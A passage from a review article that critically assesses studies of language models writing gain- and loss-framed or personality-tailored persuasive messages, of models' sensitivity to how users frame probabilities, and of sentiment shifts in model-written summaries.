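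A later study had a much lower rate of complaints. Tabaczynski, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Acceptability of Generative AI-authored Messages for Promoting Physical Activity*, asked 630 American adults aged 40 or over to sort 80 model-written text messages. Participants flagged cultural insensitivity in 4.9% of their judgements and other problems in 6.1%. These are percentages of individual judgements, so they don't show how many messages were free of faults. Most participants could also have missed a false claim, since they weren't checking the messages against medical evidence.

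Messages about sitting less drew more complaints about quality than messages about moving more. Both can be gain-framed, because a message can describe the benefits of stopping something. But the finding suggests senders should check how a model words the behaviour itself, especially when comparing frames across several kinds of advice.

### Were the messages better than human ones?

Karinshak and colleagues picked ten of GPT-3's usable messages and compared them with ten from the CDC. Each of 852 Americans read one message without being told who wrote it. Readers rated GPT-3's messages higher for argument strength and perceived effectiveness (how persuasive people say a message is), and those who read them had more favourable attitudes to vaccination. The test results imply a d of about 0.21 for argument strength, 0.15 for perceived effectiveness and 0.29 for attitudes.

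These are respectable differences for short messages, but the ten from GPT-3 were the best of 92. The experiment didn't select the CDC's messages in a comparable way, though the agency had presumably chosen them carefully. The comparison supports using GPT-3 with a human editor, but doesn't show that its typical message was better. With only ten messages from each source, one or two unusually good ones could explain much of the difference.

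GPT-3's messages also contained a higher share of words related to risk, about 5.8% compared with 1.9% in the CDC's. They were shorter too, averaging 49 words against 65, although that difference could easily be due to chance. Because the messages differed in how much they discussed risk, the experiment can't isolate the effect of having a model write them. More talk of risk doesn't necessarily mean more loss framing, since "the vaccine lowers your risk" is gain-framed.

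In a second experiment, 1,496 people rated the same messages, and some were told that the messages came from the CDC, doctors or AI. When the messages had no label, GPT-3's again scored higher for perceived effectiveness, at 3.61 out of 5 against 3.42 for the CDC's. The score for GPT-3's messages fell to 3.28 when readers were told that AI had written them. Participants also said they trusted AI less than the CDC or doctors, which may explain the drop.

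The folic acid messages did well in a similar comparison. Lim and Schmälzle compared their 30 selected messages with 30 of the most retweeted human messages on the subject. Forty women aged 25 to 35 gave Bloom's messages average ratings of 4.38 out of 5 for clarity and 4.08 for quality, compared with 3.79 and 3.36 for the human ones. A sample of 109 students also preferred Bloom's messages. But people retweet messages for many reasons besides clarity, and the human tweets hadn't been filtered in the same way. Participants also rated quality by whether a message was suitable for increasing knowledge, not whether it would persuade anyone to take folic acid.

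More evenly matched comparisons gave mixed results. *A comparison of the persuasiveness of human and ChatGPT generated pro-vaccine messages* (Xia, Song and Zhu, 2025) tested messages about HPV vaccination written by GPT-4, which was first released in 2023. The researchers specified 17 themes, such as safety, side effects and convenience, and limited each message to 100 words. Sixty Chinese students rated GPT-4's messages as more persuasive on four themes and human messages as more persuasive on one, with no significant difference on the other 12. With 17 tests, a strict correction for chance would require a p-value below about 0.003. The human advantage, on convenience, had a p-value of 0.036 and would miss that threshold, while most of GPT-4's advantages would meet it.

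Gullison and Fu asked 138 people to compare six pairs of messages each and found no significant overall preference for ChatGPT's rewrites, which were favoured by an average of 0.11 on a scale from −5 to 5. The order of the messages may have mattered more than who wrote them. The rewrites averaged 0.79 in the four pairs where they came first and −1.21 in the two where they came second. Studies that ask people or models to choose between a gain-framed and a loss-framed message should therefore put each one first equally often.

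### Studies that came closer to testing frames

The diabetes, folic acid and vaccine studies tested the general quality of messages. None had a model write matched gain and loss versions, so none had coders check that the model had produced the right frame. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024), a survey since updated to cover work up to October 2025, lists several of these studies as examples of public-health messaging, along with work by Matz and colleagues on personalised messages.

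In the inoculation project, the researchers coached ChatGPT over several rounds, then gave it material on positive and negative outcomes and asked for new messages about stem cell treatments. They report that ChatGPT continued to use open-ended questions, but they don't say whether its messages focused on the right kind of outcome.

Chang, Cai and Zhao (2025), in *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?*, tested whether a model could vary the emotional tone of a message. In 2023 they asked ChatGPT 3.5 for messages of about 500 words on five harms of smoking, including blindness and hip fractures, in either a "serious and somber" or a humorous tone. They made three versions of each kind and showed one message to each participant. A control group read about how tobacco grows. The final sample was 480 American smokers.

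The messages produced the intended emotions. On a five-point scale, the serious ones produced more fear than the humorous ones (2.45 against 2.05), while the humorous ones produced more amusement and cheerfulness (1.94 against 1.44). Compared with the control group, smokers shown the serious messages also thought they were more likely to suffer the harms described. But neither kind of message significantly increased intentions to quit.

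This test varied tone, not frame, since both kinds of message described the harms of smoking. Messages about the benefits of quitting could also be serious or humorous. Because even a 2023 model could change the tone noticeably, a sender should specify the tone for both messages in a gain/loss pair.

*Leveraging Large Language Models for Personalized Public Messaging* (Das, Bearfield and Mueller, 2025) comes closest to comparing frames. The researchers built 153 COVID-19 messages by combining 17 versions of the main text, three ways of mentioning a similar county, and three endings. One ending described a county where people followed health rules and death rates stabilised, another described a county where people ignored the rules and death rates rose further, and the third told no story. The success story resembles a gain frame and the failure story a loss frame, although both concern other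 people's behaviour instead of telling readers what will happen to them.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 then played five types of person, from someone who strongly opposed health rules to someone who fully complied with them, and chose the more persuasive message in each of thousands of pairs. The researchers repeated the exercise with 2,040 people, who picked which of the five types fitted them best. All five groups preferred success stories to failure stories, and the models' preferences closely matched people's. Simulating one group with GPT-4 cost about $15, compared with $1,200 for recruiting 400 people.

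This is promising as a cheap way to screen candidate messages, but it is weak evidence about whether models can write in a chosen frame. The messages combined set components that the researchers based largely on earlier work, and the models mainly judged the messages. Participants also saw two messages together and said which seemed more persuasive. A small preference can be clear in that comparison but make no difference to someone who reads only one message.

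Das and colleagues also created a set of messages about voting, which they tested only on models. The success and failure stories in this set contain different facts and consequences. In the success story, turnout rose by 30%, new officials repaired the roads, and the county gained economic opportunities. In the failure story, only 25% of people voted, traffic slowed, and repair bills "skyrocketed". Because of these differences, a preference for one story wouldn't show whether readers liked its frame.

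## Do language models frame their answers when nobody asks them to?

Language models often frame their answers without being asked. They give different advice when a user describes the same odds as a chance of success or a chance of failure, and their summaries often change the tone of the original text. There is less evidence that this framing changes what readers do, and that evidence is about tone rather than gain and loss frames.

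An unintended frame can have an effect at three points, and evidence for one effect isn't evidence for the others. Suppose a patient asks a model about a treatment with "a 40% chance of not working". Her wording may sway the model, so that it advises more caution than if she had mentioned the 60% chance of success. The model may produce a frame of its own by emphasizing the chance of failure. And its answer may sway her, so that she turns down a treatment she would otherwise have accepted.

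### Advice that depends on how the user puts the question

*Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, October 2026) is the most direct test of the first step. The researchers prepared 240 scenarios about health, money, education or careers, and legal or consumer rights. In one, the user is thinking of putting $8,000 of their $20,000 savings into a friend's startup. They gave each scenario four different chances of a good outcome, from 20% to 80%, and stated each chance in three ways. For a 60% chance, the neutral version gave the probability of a positive outcome as 60%, the gain version gave a 60% chance that the investment would turn out well, and the loss version gave a 40% chance that it would not.

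Seven models had to answer "yes", "no" or "uncertain" and rate the risk of the proposed action from 1 to 5. The main analysis covered 6,644 sets in which a model gave valid answers to all three versions. It compared the gain and loss versions, because the "neutral" one also mentions only the good outcome.

| Result | Sets | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Same recommendation in both frames | 4,491 | 67.6% |
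| Change into or out of "uncertain" | 2,111 | 31.8% |
| Direct reversal between "yes" and "no" | 42 | 0.6% |

The recommendation changed in 32.4% of sets. The most common change, in 1,301 sets, was from "uncertain" with the gain wording to "no" with the loss wording. In another 681 sets, "yes" became "uncertain". These two patterns make up 92% of the changes, so when the recommendation changed, it was nearly always more cautious with the loss wording.

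GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, changed its recommendation in 63% of sets, which raised the average. The other six models averaged about 27%, ranging from 22% for Qwen3-VL-235B to 33% for GPT-5. Because models sometimes answer the same question differently, Zhang and colleagues also asked three of them conversational versions of 32 scenarios several times. Answers disagreed 7% of the time when the wording was the same and 34% of the time when the frames differed, so chance variation explains only a small part of the effect.

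The text of the advice also reflected the user's frame. Three people rated 140 pairs of answers without knowing which frame the user had used. They thought the answers to loss-worded questions made the action sound riskier (3.51 out of 5, against 3.24) and guided the user more directly (3.55 against 3.23). The difference in directness makes sense, since "no" is more direct than "uncertain".

A model may have reason to consider the wording. Sher and McKenzie's work on information leakage suggests that someone who mentions only the chance of failure may be revealing doubts, which a human adviser might reasonably take into account. But a user who has copied a failure rate from a leaflet has revealed no such doubts. The scenarios also leave out much that a good adviser would want to know, such as how bad failure would be, so the study can't show which of the two recommendations was better.

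### Rewriting the odds in a standard form

Zhang and colleagues tested two remedies on the conversational questions. In the first, they instructed the model to work out both probabilities and ignore whether the wording was positive or negative. In the second, which they call probability canonicalization, they replaced the user's statement with a standard sentence that gives both probabilities. Whether the user states a 60% chance of success or a 40% chance of failure, the replacement gives a 60% chance of a positive outcome and a 40% chance of no positive outcome.

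| Version of the question | Recommendation changed | Extra risk with loss wording (five-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Conversational, with no remedy | 34.2% | 0.36 |
| With an instruction to ignore the frame | 22.8% | 0.15 |
| Odds in the standard form | 6.7% | −0.01 |

Putting the gain and loss statements into a standard form almost eliminates the difference between the model's answers because it makes the two questions identical, but the model remains as sensitive to frames as before. The remaining 6.7% is about the rate at which the model gives different answers when asked the same question twice.

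Before answering, a medical chatbot could restate a patient's odds in a standard sentence that gives the chances of both the good and the bad outcome, so that two patients with the same prognosis get the same advice. However, the software would have to recognise the probability in a rambling message and calculate its complement correctly, and many people describe their chances without using numbers. The standard sentence also puts the good outcome first. If the order affects the advice, every user will get the same slant. Swapping the two halves of the sentence would test for this.

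### Does reasoning protect a model?

*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared 20 models with 360 Americans on choices between gambles, such as one with a 70% chance of winning $100. The models fell into two groups. Reasoning models, which are trained to work through problems step by step, mostly chose the gamble with the higher expected payoff, and the frame made little difference to their choices. Conversational models were very sensitive to the frame, more so than people. Comparisons between related open models suggest that training in mathematical reasoning is the main reason for the split.

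This seems to conflict with the study of advice, in which GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both reasoning models, changed their recommendations in about a third of sets. Ge and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro and found it largely insensitive to framing. The most likely explanation is that reasoning helps a model choose between two gambles, because it can calculate the answer, but may not help much with a question that calls for judgement, such as "Should I invest in my friend's startup?"

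The two studies also use "frame" differently. Ge and colleagues score a model as consistent if it chooses one gamble in the gain version and the other in the loss version. Switching is right if the loss version turns each prize into a loss of the same size, which changes the outcomes as well as the wording.

The researchers scored people as a single group, so comparing models with people also needs care. If 60% of people choose a gamble in the gain version and 50% choose it in the loss version, the formula gives a consistency of 0.9 out of 1. A model that always picks that gamble in both versions scores zero. A group that splits fairly evenly will therefore look consistent even if many of its members are not.

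### Does more information help?

People and models can often read more about their options before choosing. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, Chandramouli and Gernand (November 2026) tested whether this extra information makes the wording matter less. They used four scenarios similar to the disease problem, about an outbreak, a reserve fund, a storm and a wildfire. Each offered a safe option that would save a third of what was at stake and a gamble that would save everything or nothing. The researchers wrote a gain version and a loss version of each scenario for the models.

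Before each choice, a model either got no cards or could read up to two, three or four of seven cards on subjects such as cost, timing and the worst case. The six models made 11,519 choices. The table shows how many percentage points more often they chose the safe option with gain wording than with loss wording.

| Model | No cards | 2 cards | 3 cards | 4 cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
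| GPT-4o | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 |

Every gap was smaller with two cards than with none, but GPT-4o-mini's gap then grew larger than it had been with none. The cards may also have reduced the gaps for a reason unrelated to framing. Most of their details counted against the gamble, and models that read gain wording already chose the safe option nearly every time. Any extra push towards the safe option could therefore only raise how often models chose it under loss wording, which would narrow the gap. The prompt format also changed between no cards and two, because models with cards first had to choose which to read.

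For GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, nearly all of the gap that remained with cards came from the outbreak described in terms of deaths. Without the outbreak scenario, their gaps were three points or less. The deaths version closely resembles the published disease problem, so these models may have been repeating a pattern from their training text. They may also have responded to the mention of deaths, since the gain version doesn't say that anyone will die.

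Chandramouli and Gernand gave the same cards to 198 students. When students opened at most one card, they chose the safe option in 69% of gain-worded decisions and 49% of loss-worded ones. There was no clear difference when they opened more. But every student read the outbreak and the fund worded as gains, then the storm and the wildfire worded as losses, in that order. Students also chose how many cards to open. The comparison therefore can't show whether the wording caused the difference or whether reading more cards would remove it.

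All six models date from 2024 or 2025 and answered without reasoning first. Reasoning models might do better on these scenarios, since two of the four give exact odds.

### Changing the model instead of the prompt

In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce biases by changing a model's internal activity. They recorded the activity of two open models as the models processed prompts that encouraged a mental shortcut and prompts that warned against it. They used the average difference between the two sets of recordings as a direction to subtract from each model's activity while it answered. This technique, called steering, reduced the share of biased answers by 26–32%.

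Steering in random directions also reduced bias, and the learned directions did only 1.6% better, so much of the improvement may have come from disturbing the model rather than from removing a particular bias. Steering against errors of judgement also lowered one model's average score on other benchmarks by 19 percentage points. Prompts that warned against bias made models less likely to favour the first option in a list, but slightly reduced their accuracy on judgement tasks.

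The paper lists framing as a type of bias, but its experiments tested others, such as the influence of irrelevant numbers and the order of options. It therefore doesn't show that steering would make a model ignore gain and loss wording. *A Push Down the Mountain* (Margolin, 2026), unfinished work on one small model, found that adding the internal state associated with loss wording did not reproduce the wording's effect. *DeFrame* (2026) found that positive and negative versions of a question can give quite different measurements of a model's bias, and it proposes a method for reducing social bias that takes framing into account.

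### Do summaries change the frame of their source?

A model can also introduce a frame when its instructions are neutral. Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, found that model-written summaries differed in sentiment from their source in 26% of cases. Sentiment here means whether a text is positive, neutral or negative overall, which differs from its gain or loss frame.

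The changes went in both directions. *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, reports results for 1,000 product reviews. GPT-3.5's summary was more positive than the review in 7.9% of cases and more negative in 8.1%. Most of these changes were to or from neutral.

Some changes in sentiment between a text and its summary may not be distortions. In one example, a long review praises a tablet's apps but ends with the buyer returning it because of poor storage. The summary keeps both the praise and the return. The sentiment software rated the review neutral and the summary negative, though many readers would consider the summary fair.

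According to *Soft Deception by Design*, a set of slides on the US Federal Trade Commission's website, AI summaries of hotel reviews made sentiment more positive on average, especially for low-quality hotels and those with few reviews. The larger shift for low-quality hotels could arise without the model favouring them in particular, if it described every hotel in the same mildly pleasant tone, but the effect on travellers would be the same.

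Language models can change the emphasis of news when they summarize it. Pastorino and Moosavi (2025), in *Frame In, Frame Out*, tested 27 models and found that the models' summaries often contained more framing than summaries written by people, with high rates for science and public health. They define framing as selective emphasis and omission, which is closer to political framing than to a choice between gain and loss.

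These studies don't show which frame a model tends to use when someone asks it for a health message without specifying a frame. The closest evidence is that the GPT-3 vaccine messages Karinshak and colleagues tested often mentioned risk, but both gain-framed and loss-framed messages can do that.

### Do the changes sway readers?

Alessa and colleagues also tested the third step by having 70 people read either original product reviews or model-written summaries and say whether they would buy the products. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* reports that they said yes in 84% of cases after reading a summary and 52% after reading a review. This is a difference of 32 percentage points, or a relative increase of about 62%, although the university describes it as "32% more likely".

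The figure doesn't apply to summaries in general, because the researchers chose examples with extreme changes, such as from negative to positive. In the earlier breakdown, only 1.4–2.2% of product-review summaries went from negative to positive, depending on the model. A summary can also leave out complaints, so readers may have been responding to missing facts as well as to a different tone. The experiment does show that a badly skewed summary can change what people say they would buy.

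No comparable experiment has tested how a gain or loss frame in a user's question affects a model's advice and, through it, the user's decision. The small average difference in effect between gain-framed and loss-framed messages is a poor guide to what such an experiment would find, because those messages recommend the same act in different words. A model may change the recommendation itself when a patient mentions the chance of failure instead of the chance of success.

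## Do people respond to the framed and tailored messages that models write?

People tend to rate a message more highly when a language model has written it for someone like them. There is less evidence that such messages change attitudes or spending, and nearly all of it concerns tailoring to personality, politics or demographics, not the choice between gain and loss frames. In the most direct test of frames, people preferred gain-framed messages about exercise to loss-framed ones, but only one part of the trial assigned frames at random, and that part used fixed templates instead of model-written text.

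### A month of messages about exercise

Song, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Tailored Behavior-Change Messaging for Physical Activity*, sent people one motivational message a day for four weeks of a 30-day trial. Each message was gain-framed or loss-framed, prompted people to track their own activity, or compared them with others. Ninety-three people enrolled and 54 participated actively. Every day they wrote a few lines about their day and reported how confident they felt about exercising, how likely they were to join others, and whether they were more focused on promotion or prevention. They also rated each message from 1 to 5 for how appropriate, relatable or useful it was, which the researchers call acceptance.

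Each day, the software picked one of five delivery methods at random for each person.

| Delivery method | What chose the type of message | What supplied the text | Average acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Chance | Fixed template | 2.62 |
| Algorithm alone | Adaptive algorithm | Fixed template | 2.76 |
| Model alone | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | 3.79 |
| Model with history | GPT-4 Turbo, which also saw earlier messages | GPT-4 Turbo | 3.89 |
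| Algorithm and model | Adaptive algorithm | GPT-4 Turbo | 3.79 |

The adaptive algorithm is a contextual bandit, named after the "one-armed bandit" or slot machine. A gambler facing several machines with unknown payouts has to balance trying each one against playing the one that has paid best so far. Here the machines are the four types of message and the payout is the acceptance rating. The algorithm predicts that rating with a simple sum:

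predicted rating = score for the person's state that day + score for the type of message

It then works in three steps.

1. It keeps a range of plausible values for each score and draws one value at random from each range.
2. It sends the type of message with the highest predicted rating.
3. It uses the person's actual rating to narrow the ranges.

Early on, the ranges are wide, so the algorithm tries all four types. As ratings come in, it settles on the types that people like.

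As Song and colleagues write the formula, however, a person's state adds the same score to every message type. Suppose the gain frame has a score of 1.2 and the loss frame 0.7. For someone whose state scores 2.0, the predicted ratings are 3.2 and 2.7. For someone whose state scores 1.5, they are 2.7 and 2.2. The gain frame's predicted rating is 0.5 higher in both cases. The algorithm can therefore learn which type people like best overall, but not that different people do better with different types. For that, it would need a separate state score for each type. Any matching of messages to people in this trial must have come from GPT-4 Turbo.

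### Why the gain frame's lead is hard to interpret

Gain-framed messages had an average acceptance of 3.74, compared with 3.22 for self-monitoring, 3.13 for social comparison and 2.93 for loss-framed messages. The 0.81-point gap between gain and loss frames is large, but these averages pool the templates with GPT-4 Turbo's texts, which people rated about a point higher. Of the 936 messages with a recorded type, 404 were gain-framed and 153 loss-framed, whereas random selection would have produced about 234 of each type. If GPT-4 Turbo caused much of that imbalance, the gain-frame average includes more of its higher-rated texts.

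A statistical model that adjusts for the delivery method and the person's state reduces the gap to about 0.53 points. Based on the spread of the ratings, that is about 0.4 standard deviations. This is roughly seven times the average difference in persuasion in O'Keefe and Jensen's review of prevention messages.

Even the smaller gap may not be due to the frame. GPT-4 Turbo chose the message type after reading people's comments about their day, and the statistical model adjusts for their mood and stress ratings but not for those comments. If GPT-4 Turbo sent loss-framed messages to people whose comments showed they had no time to exercise, those people might have rated any message poorly. Only the first delivery method chose the type at random, and it supplied 181 of the rated messages, or about 45 of each type.

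The messages also differed in more than their frame. In the gain-framed template, a 30-minute walk "could improve your heart health", energy and mood, while in the loss-framed one, skipping the walk "increases your risk" of weight gain, poor sleep and heart problems. The loss-framed claim is firmer and brings up the reader's weight. GPT-4 Turbo's loss-framed messages mixed the two frames. All three published examples include a gain-framed sentence, such as one suggesting that a quick walk can clear the mind.

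Regulatory focus did not clearly affect which frame people preferred. GPT-4 Turbo's instructions paired gain frames with promotion focus and loss frames with prevention focus. If this matching worked, the gain frame's lead should have been larger among more promotion-focused people. The estimates imply that the lead grew by 0.07 points for each step on a scale from −3 to +3, but they are so imprecise that the true figure could be zero, negative or several times larger.

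The biggest limitation is that the published results report acceptance but not step counts. Someone can dislike a warning and still go for a walk, so acceptance doesn't show whether a message changed behavior. Only 28 people completed motivation questionnaires at both the start and end, and no change was significant after correcting for the number of questions. The final questionnaire also coincided with exams, which several participants gave as a reason for not exercising.

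The trial gives somewhat better evidence that people liked GPT-4 Turbo's texts, because researchers chose at random who got a template each day. But the model's texts were much longer and more personal than the templates, and Song and colleagues acknowledge that length alone may have raised the ratings. Researchers could separate the two explanations by asking the model for equally long messages that aren't tailored to the reader's circumstances.

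### Negative statements about climate change

In *How convincing are AI-generated moral arguments for climate action?*, Nisbett and Spaiser (2023) found a preference in the other direction in a pilot survey of 371 people in Britain. They asked GPT-3 for positive and negative statements on six moral themes, such as compassion, fairness and loyalty, then selected some of its statements and added a smaller number of their own. They randomly assigned half of the participants to rate the negative statements on a six-point scale and the other half to rate the positive ones.

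The negative statements were more convincing on every theme except purity and being a good ancestor to future generations. On compassion, they averaged 5.1, while the best positive statement scored 4.8. On fairness, the figures were 5.1 and 4.7. The highest score, 5.38, went to a positive statement that the Earth is our only home and we have a responsibility to protect it.

Random assignment makes this a fairer comparison than the exercise trial, but the statements were not matched gain/loss pairs. For example, "Climate change is already costing lives" describes a present harm without mentioning what would happen if people acted or failed to act, so it is negative but not loss-framed. Among the top-rated statements, the closest to a matched pair are two on purity. One is that limiting warming will prevent thousands of extinctions, and the other is that higher temperatures will cause extinctions.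 The gain-framed statement scored slightly higher, at 5.08 compared with 4.95.

GPT-3 also had trouble writing positive statements about fairness and authority, so some positive statements may have scored poorly because the writing was weak. A negative tone did not always help. Nisbett and Spaiser found that a statement designed to make people feel guilty towards future generations was less convincing than others on the same theme.

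### Matching messages to personality

An influential early set of experiments, published in 2024, used GPT-3 and ChatGPT to tailor advertisements and appeals to people with particular traits. The prompts were very short. One asked for an iPhone ad for someone "extraverted and enthusiastic", and another for someone "reserved and quiet". Participants saw the two ads side by side, said which was more effective and by how much, and then completed a personality questionnaire.

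The table shows how strongly each trait predicted a preference for the matching ad. A coefficient of 0.40 means that people who scored one standard deviation higher on the trait preferred the matching ad by an extra 0.40 standard deviations. An asterisk marks a statistically significant result.

| Ads | People | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
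| iPhone, first experiment | 120 | 0.36* | 0.29* | 0.40* | −0.17 |
| iPhone, second experiment | 471 | 0.16* | 0.20* | 0.29* | 0.00 |
| Nike sneakers | 192 | 0.19* | 0.08 | 0.19* | 0.00 |

Matching by extraversion and openness worked in all three experiments, though the coefficients were smaller in the two larger ones. In the second iPhone experiment, some participants learned that AI had written the ads, and others also learned that it had tailored them to personality. Neither disclosure clearly changed the effect of matching.

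The 192 people who saw the sneaker ads also compared two messages about exercise, one written for a "prevention-focused person" and one for a promotion-focused person. This is the part of the research closest to framing. The coefficient for regulatory focus was 0.12 (95% confidence interval −0.03 to 0.27, p = 0.125), so it isn't clear that matching the message to the person helped. But the interval includes 0.15, the average correlation that Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues found for frames matched to the person. If the true coefficient is 0.12, an experiment of this size would detect it only about a third of the time. An 80% chance of detecting it would require around 600 people.

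The prompts let ChatGPT vary the outcomes, arguments and tone as well as the frame, so even a clear result would have been weak evidence about the effects of gain and loss frames.

Later experiments in the series used stricter tests. When 192 people rated iPhone ads one at a time, they said they would pay $33 more for the phone in the extraverted ad for each standard deviation increase in their own extraversion. In a preregistered experiment, 320 people each saw only one iPhone ad and one political speech. Matching the message to the reader improved ratings of both (coefficients of 0.25 and 0.23) but had no clear effect on how much people said they would spend or donate (0.04 and 0.08).

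The last experiment was the only one to compare tailored ads with generic ones. ChatGPT wrote ads for 297 people whose personalities the researchers had measured months earlier. When people judged their first ad for a weekend in Rome, those who saw a tailored version said they would pay $117 more than those who saw a generic one. For sneakers, the difference was about $5 and not significant. The amounts were hypothetical, so they are closer to intentions than to behaviour.

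Most of the series therefore shows that people prefer an ad written for their own personality to one written for a different personality. A sender who has a good generic ad also needs to know how much tailoring would improve on it, and the results were clear on this for one of the two products.

### How the topic can outweigh the reader

Xu, Zhou and Zhao (2026), in *How topic content shapes LLM personality-tailored persuasion*, investigated why matching messages to personality often fails. In their first experiment, 189 people in China compared messages that GPT-4 wrote about smartwatches and flu vaccines for people high or low in openness or conscientiousness. Matching worked for only one of the four pairs, the vaccine messages based on conscientiousness.

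The wording of the messages may explain this. GPT-4's smartwatch ad for less open people listed useful functions such as health data and payments, while the one for more open people called the watch "a timepiece of art". The second ad had the right style but left out most of the reasons for buying a smartwatch.

In the second experiment, Xu and colleagues told GPT-4 which features both versions had to mention, a method they call semantic anchoring. Matching then had a significant effect for three of the four pairs among 219 new participants (d = 0.32 to 0.45). In a third experiment with 210 people and more varied topics, 16 of 18 tests were significant. These results are weaker evidence than 18 independent tests would give, because they come from six pairs of messages that each participant rated in three similar ways.

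Anchoring probably helps, but it didn't strengthen every effect. For the vaccine messages based on conscientiousness, matching had an effect of d = 0.64 to 0.72 without anchoring and at most 0.45 with it. Without anchoring, GPT-4 may have given conscientious people different arguments as well as a different style, and the different arguments may have helped persuade them. Some of the change could also be due to chance, because the experiments used separate groups of people.

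Some styles appealed to nearly everyone. Participants preferred a lively, extraverted ad for a music festival by 0.65 to 0.74 standard deviations, measured from no preference. They also preferred warm, agreeable appeals for disaster relief and conscientious messages about vaccination. Xu and colleagues call these preferences topic stereotypes.

When everyone strongly prefers the same message, tailoring can be pointless even if matching works. Suppose extraverts and introverts differ by d = 0.68 in their preference for the lively festival ad, the largest matching effect in the third experiment. If the groups are equal in size, the introverts' average preference is 0.34 below the overall average. The overall average is at least 0.65, so introverts still prefer the lively ad by about 0.31 or more, and the sender should give it to everyone. Tailoring the frame is likewise pointless when both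 groups prefer the same frame.

General appeals can also do well without any information about the reader. In *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025), people chose model-written ads over human-written ones 51% of the time when both were tailored to personality, and 59% when both used general appeals such as authority or scarcity. These figures come from separate experiments that compared the model with human writers, so they don't show that a general appeal would beat a tailored one.

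### Tests with donations and political attitudes

Ratings are the easiest outcome to improve, so experiments that measure whether people will give something up are more informative. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) gave Americans a ten-cent bonus that they could keep or divide among six cancer charities. Each participant read six short appeals, three from GPT-4.5 and three from human writers. In each set of three, one was generic, one was tailored to the participant's age, gender, politics and religiosity, and one was tailored to someone with the opposite profile. For example, an older, religious, right-leaning man would see an appeal meant for a young, non-religious, left-leaning woman.

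In the first experiment, with 658 people, tailored appeals did not raise significantly more money than generic ones. Wrongly tailored appeals received a share of participants' donations that was 3.8 percentage points lower than the share correctly tailored appeals received. In the second experiment, with 642 people, correctly tailored appeals raised more money than generic or wrongly tailored ones.

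| Outcome in the second experiment | Correctly tailored | Generic | Wrongly tailored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of the bonus given to each appeal, human and model-written | 13.7% | 11.1% | 11.0% |
| Persuasiveness of model-written appeals (out of 7) | 4.93 | 4.94 | 4.55 |

The benefit in the first row is 2.6% of ten cents, or about a quarter of a cent per appeal. It is unlikely to reflect better tailoring by the model, because Caffier and colleagues reused GPT-4.5's appeals from the first experiment and recruited new human writers, who this time wrote for people like themselves. The effect of tailoring on donations did not differ significantly between human-written and model-written appeals, but the experiment may have been too small to detect a modest difference.

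The two rows have different implications for a sender whose data are unreliable. Let a be the share of people the sender profiles correctly, g the benefit of correct tailoring over a generic appeal, and c the cost of wrong tailoring. Tailoring is worthwhile on average if

a × g > (1 − a) × c

For donations in the second experiment, g was 2.6 and c was 0.1, so tailoring would raise the average donation even if the sender got only about 4% of profiles right. For the persuasiveness of GPT-4.5's appeals, c was 0.39 and correct tailoring had no benefit, so a generic appeal would be better however good the data. Caffier and colleagues advise using generic appeals when the data are doubtful. That is sensible given the penalty in the first experiment, although most real mistakes would be milder than reversing someone's entire profile.

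In a larger test using political messages, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, 2025) had GPT-4 argue against people's existing views in two experiments, one on immigration with 1,862 Americans and one on school education with 1,819. Some participants read a generic message, and others read one tailored to information they had given about themselves. Two other groups had short conversations with GPT-4, and control groups received no persuasion on the issue.

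Most of these approaches moved attitudes by 2.5 to 4 percentage points compared with the control groups. Tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than generic ones. The researchers calculated that the experiments could reliably detect a difference of about 1.5 points or more, so tailoring may still have a small benefit.

Argyle and colleagues also compared one-sentence summaries of the messages and found that GPT-4's tailoring changed the presentation but left the arguments much the same. The comparison is fair because neither group received better arguments, but the experiments provide little evidence about tailoring that gives each person a different reason to change their mind.

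Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Letters from the Future*, gave American parents either a factual climate report, a letter from an unnamed person living in 2050, or a letter from their own child in 2050. AI wrote the child's letter using the name, age, gender and location that the parents supplied. Every version described both a future with strong climate policies and one without them, so readers learned what they stood to gain and to lose.

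Both kinds of letter increased empathy for future generations, but neither detectably changed support for climate policies or whether parents donated a 50-cent bonus to plant trees. Compared with the report, the child's letter raised the donation rate by an estimated four percentage points (interval −2 to 10). The estimate for the stranger's letter was three points, so personalizing the letter with the child's name and age added little or nothing.

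The main analysis included only the 1,654 parents who read about both futures: 659 in the report group, 515 in the group with a stranger's letter and 480 in the group with a child's letter. If the groups started out equal in size, about 82% of parents finished the report but only 59% finished their child's letter. Those who finished the letter may have cared more about the climate to begin with, which would tend to make it look more effective than it was. This makes the lack of a clear effect more notable. The low completion rate would also limit the letter's usefulness in practice.

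The kind of data used for tailoring may explain these results. According to Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion?* (2026), the marketing researcher Jake Teeny thinks demographic information may be too broad to be very useful, and expects more from data on people's values, preferences and behaviour. The donation appeals relied mainly on demographics, along with politics and religiosity, while the more successful ads used personality. But the ad experiments also relied more on ratings and hypothetical spending. To find out whether the data or the outcome measured explains the difference, researchers would have to tailor the same appeal to demographics for some people and to personality for others, then measure real donations from both groups.

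Individualised messages beat generic ones in only one of the two donation experiments and in neither of the experiments on political attitudes. Kellogg Insight reports that individualised messages generally do better in existing research, which is too favourable a summary of these experiments.

### Adapting to heart rate and pupil size

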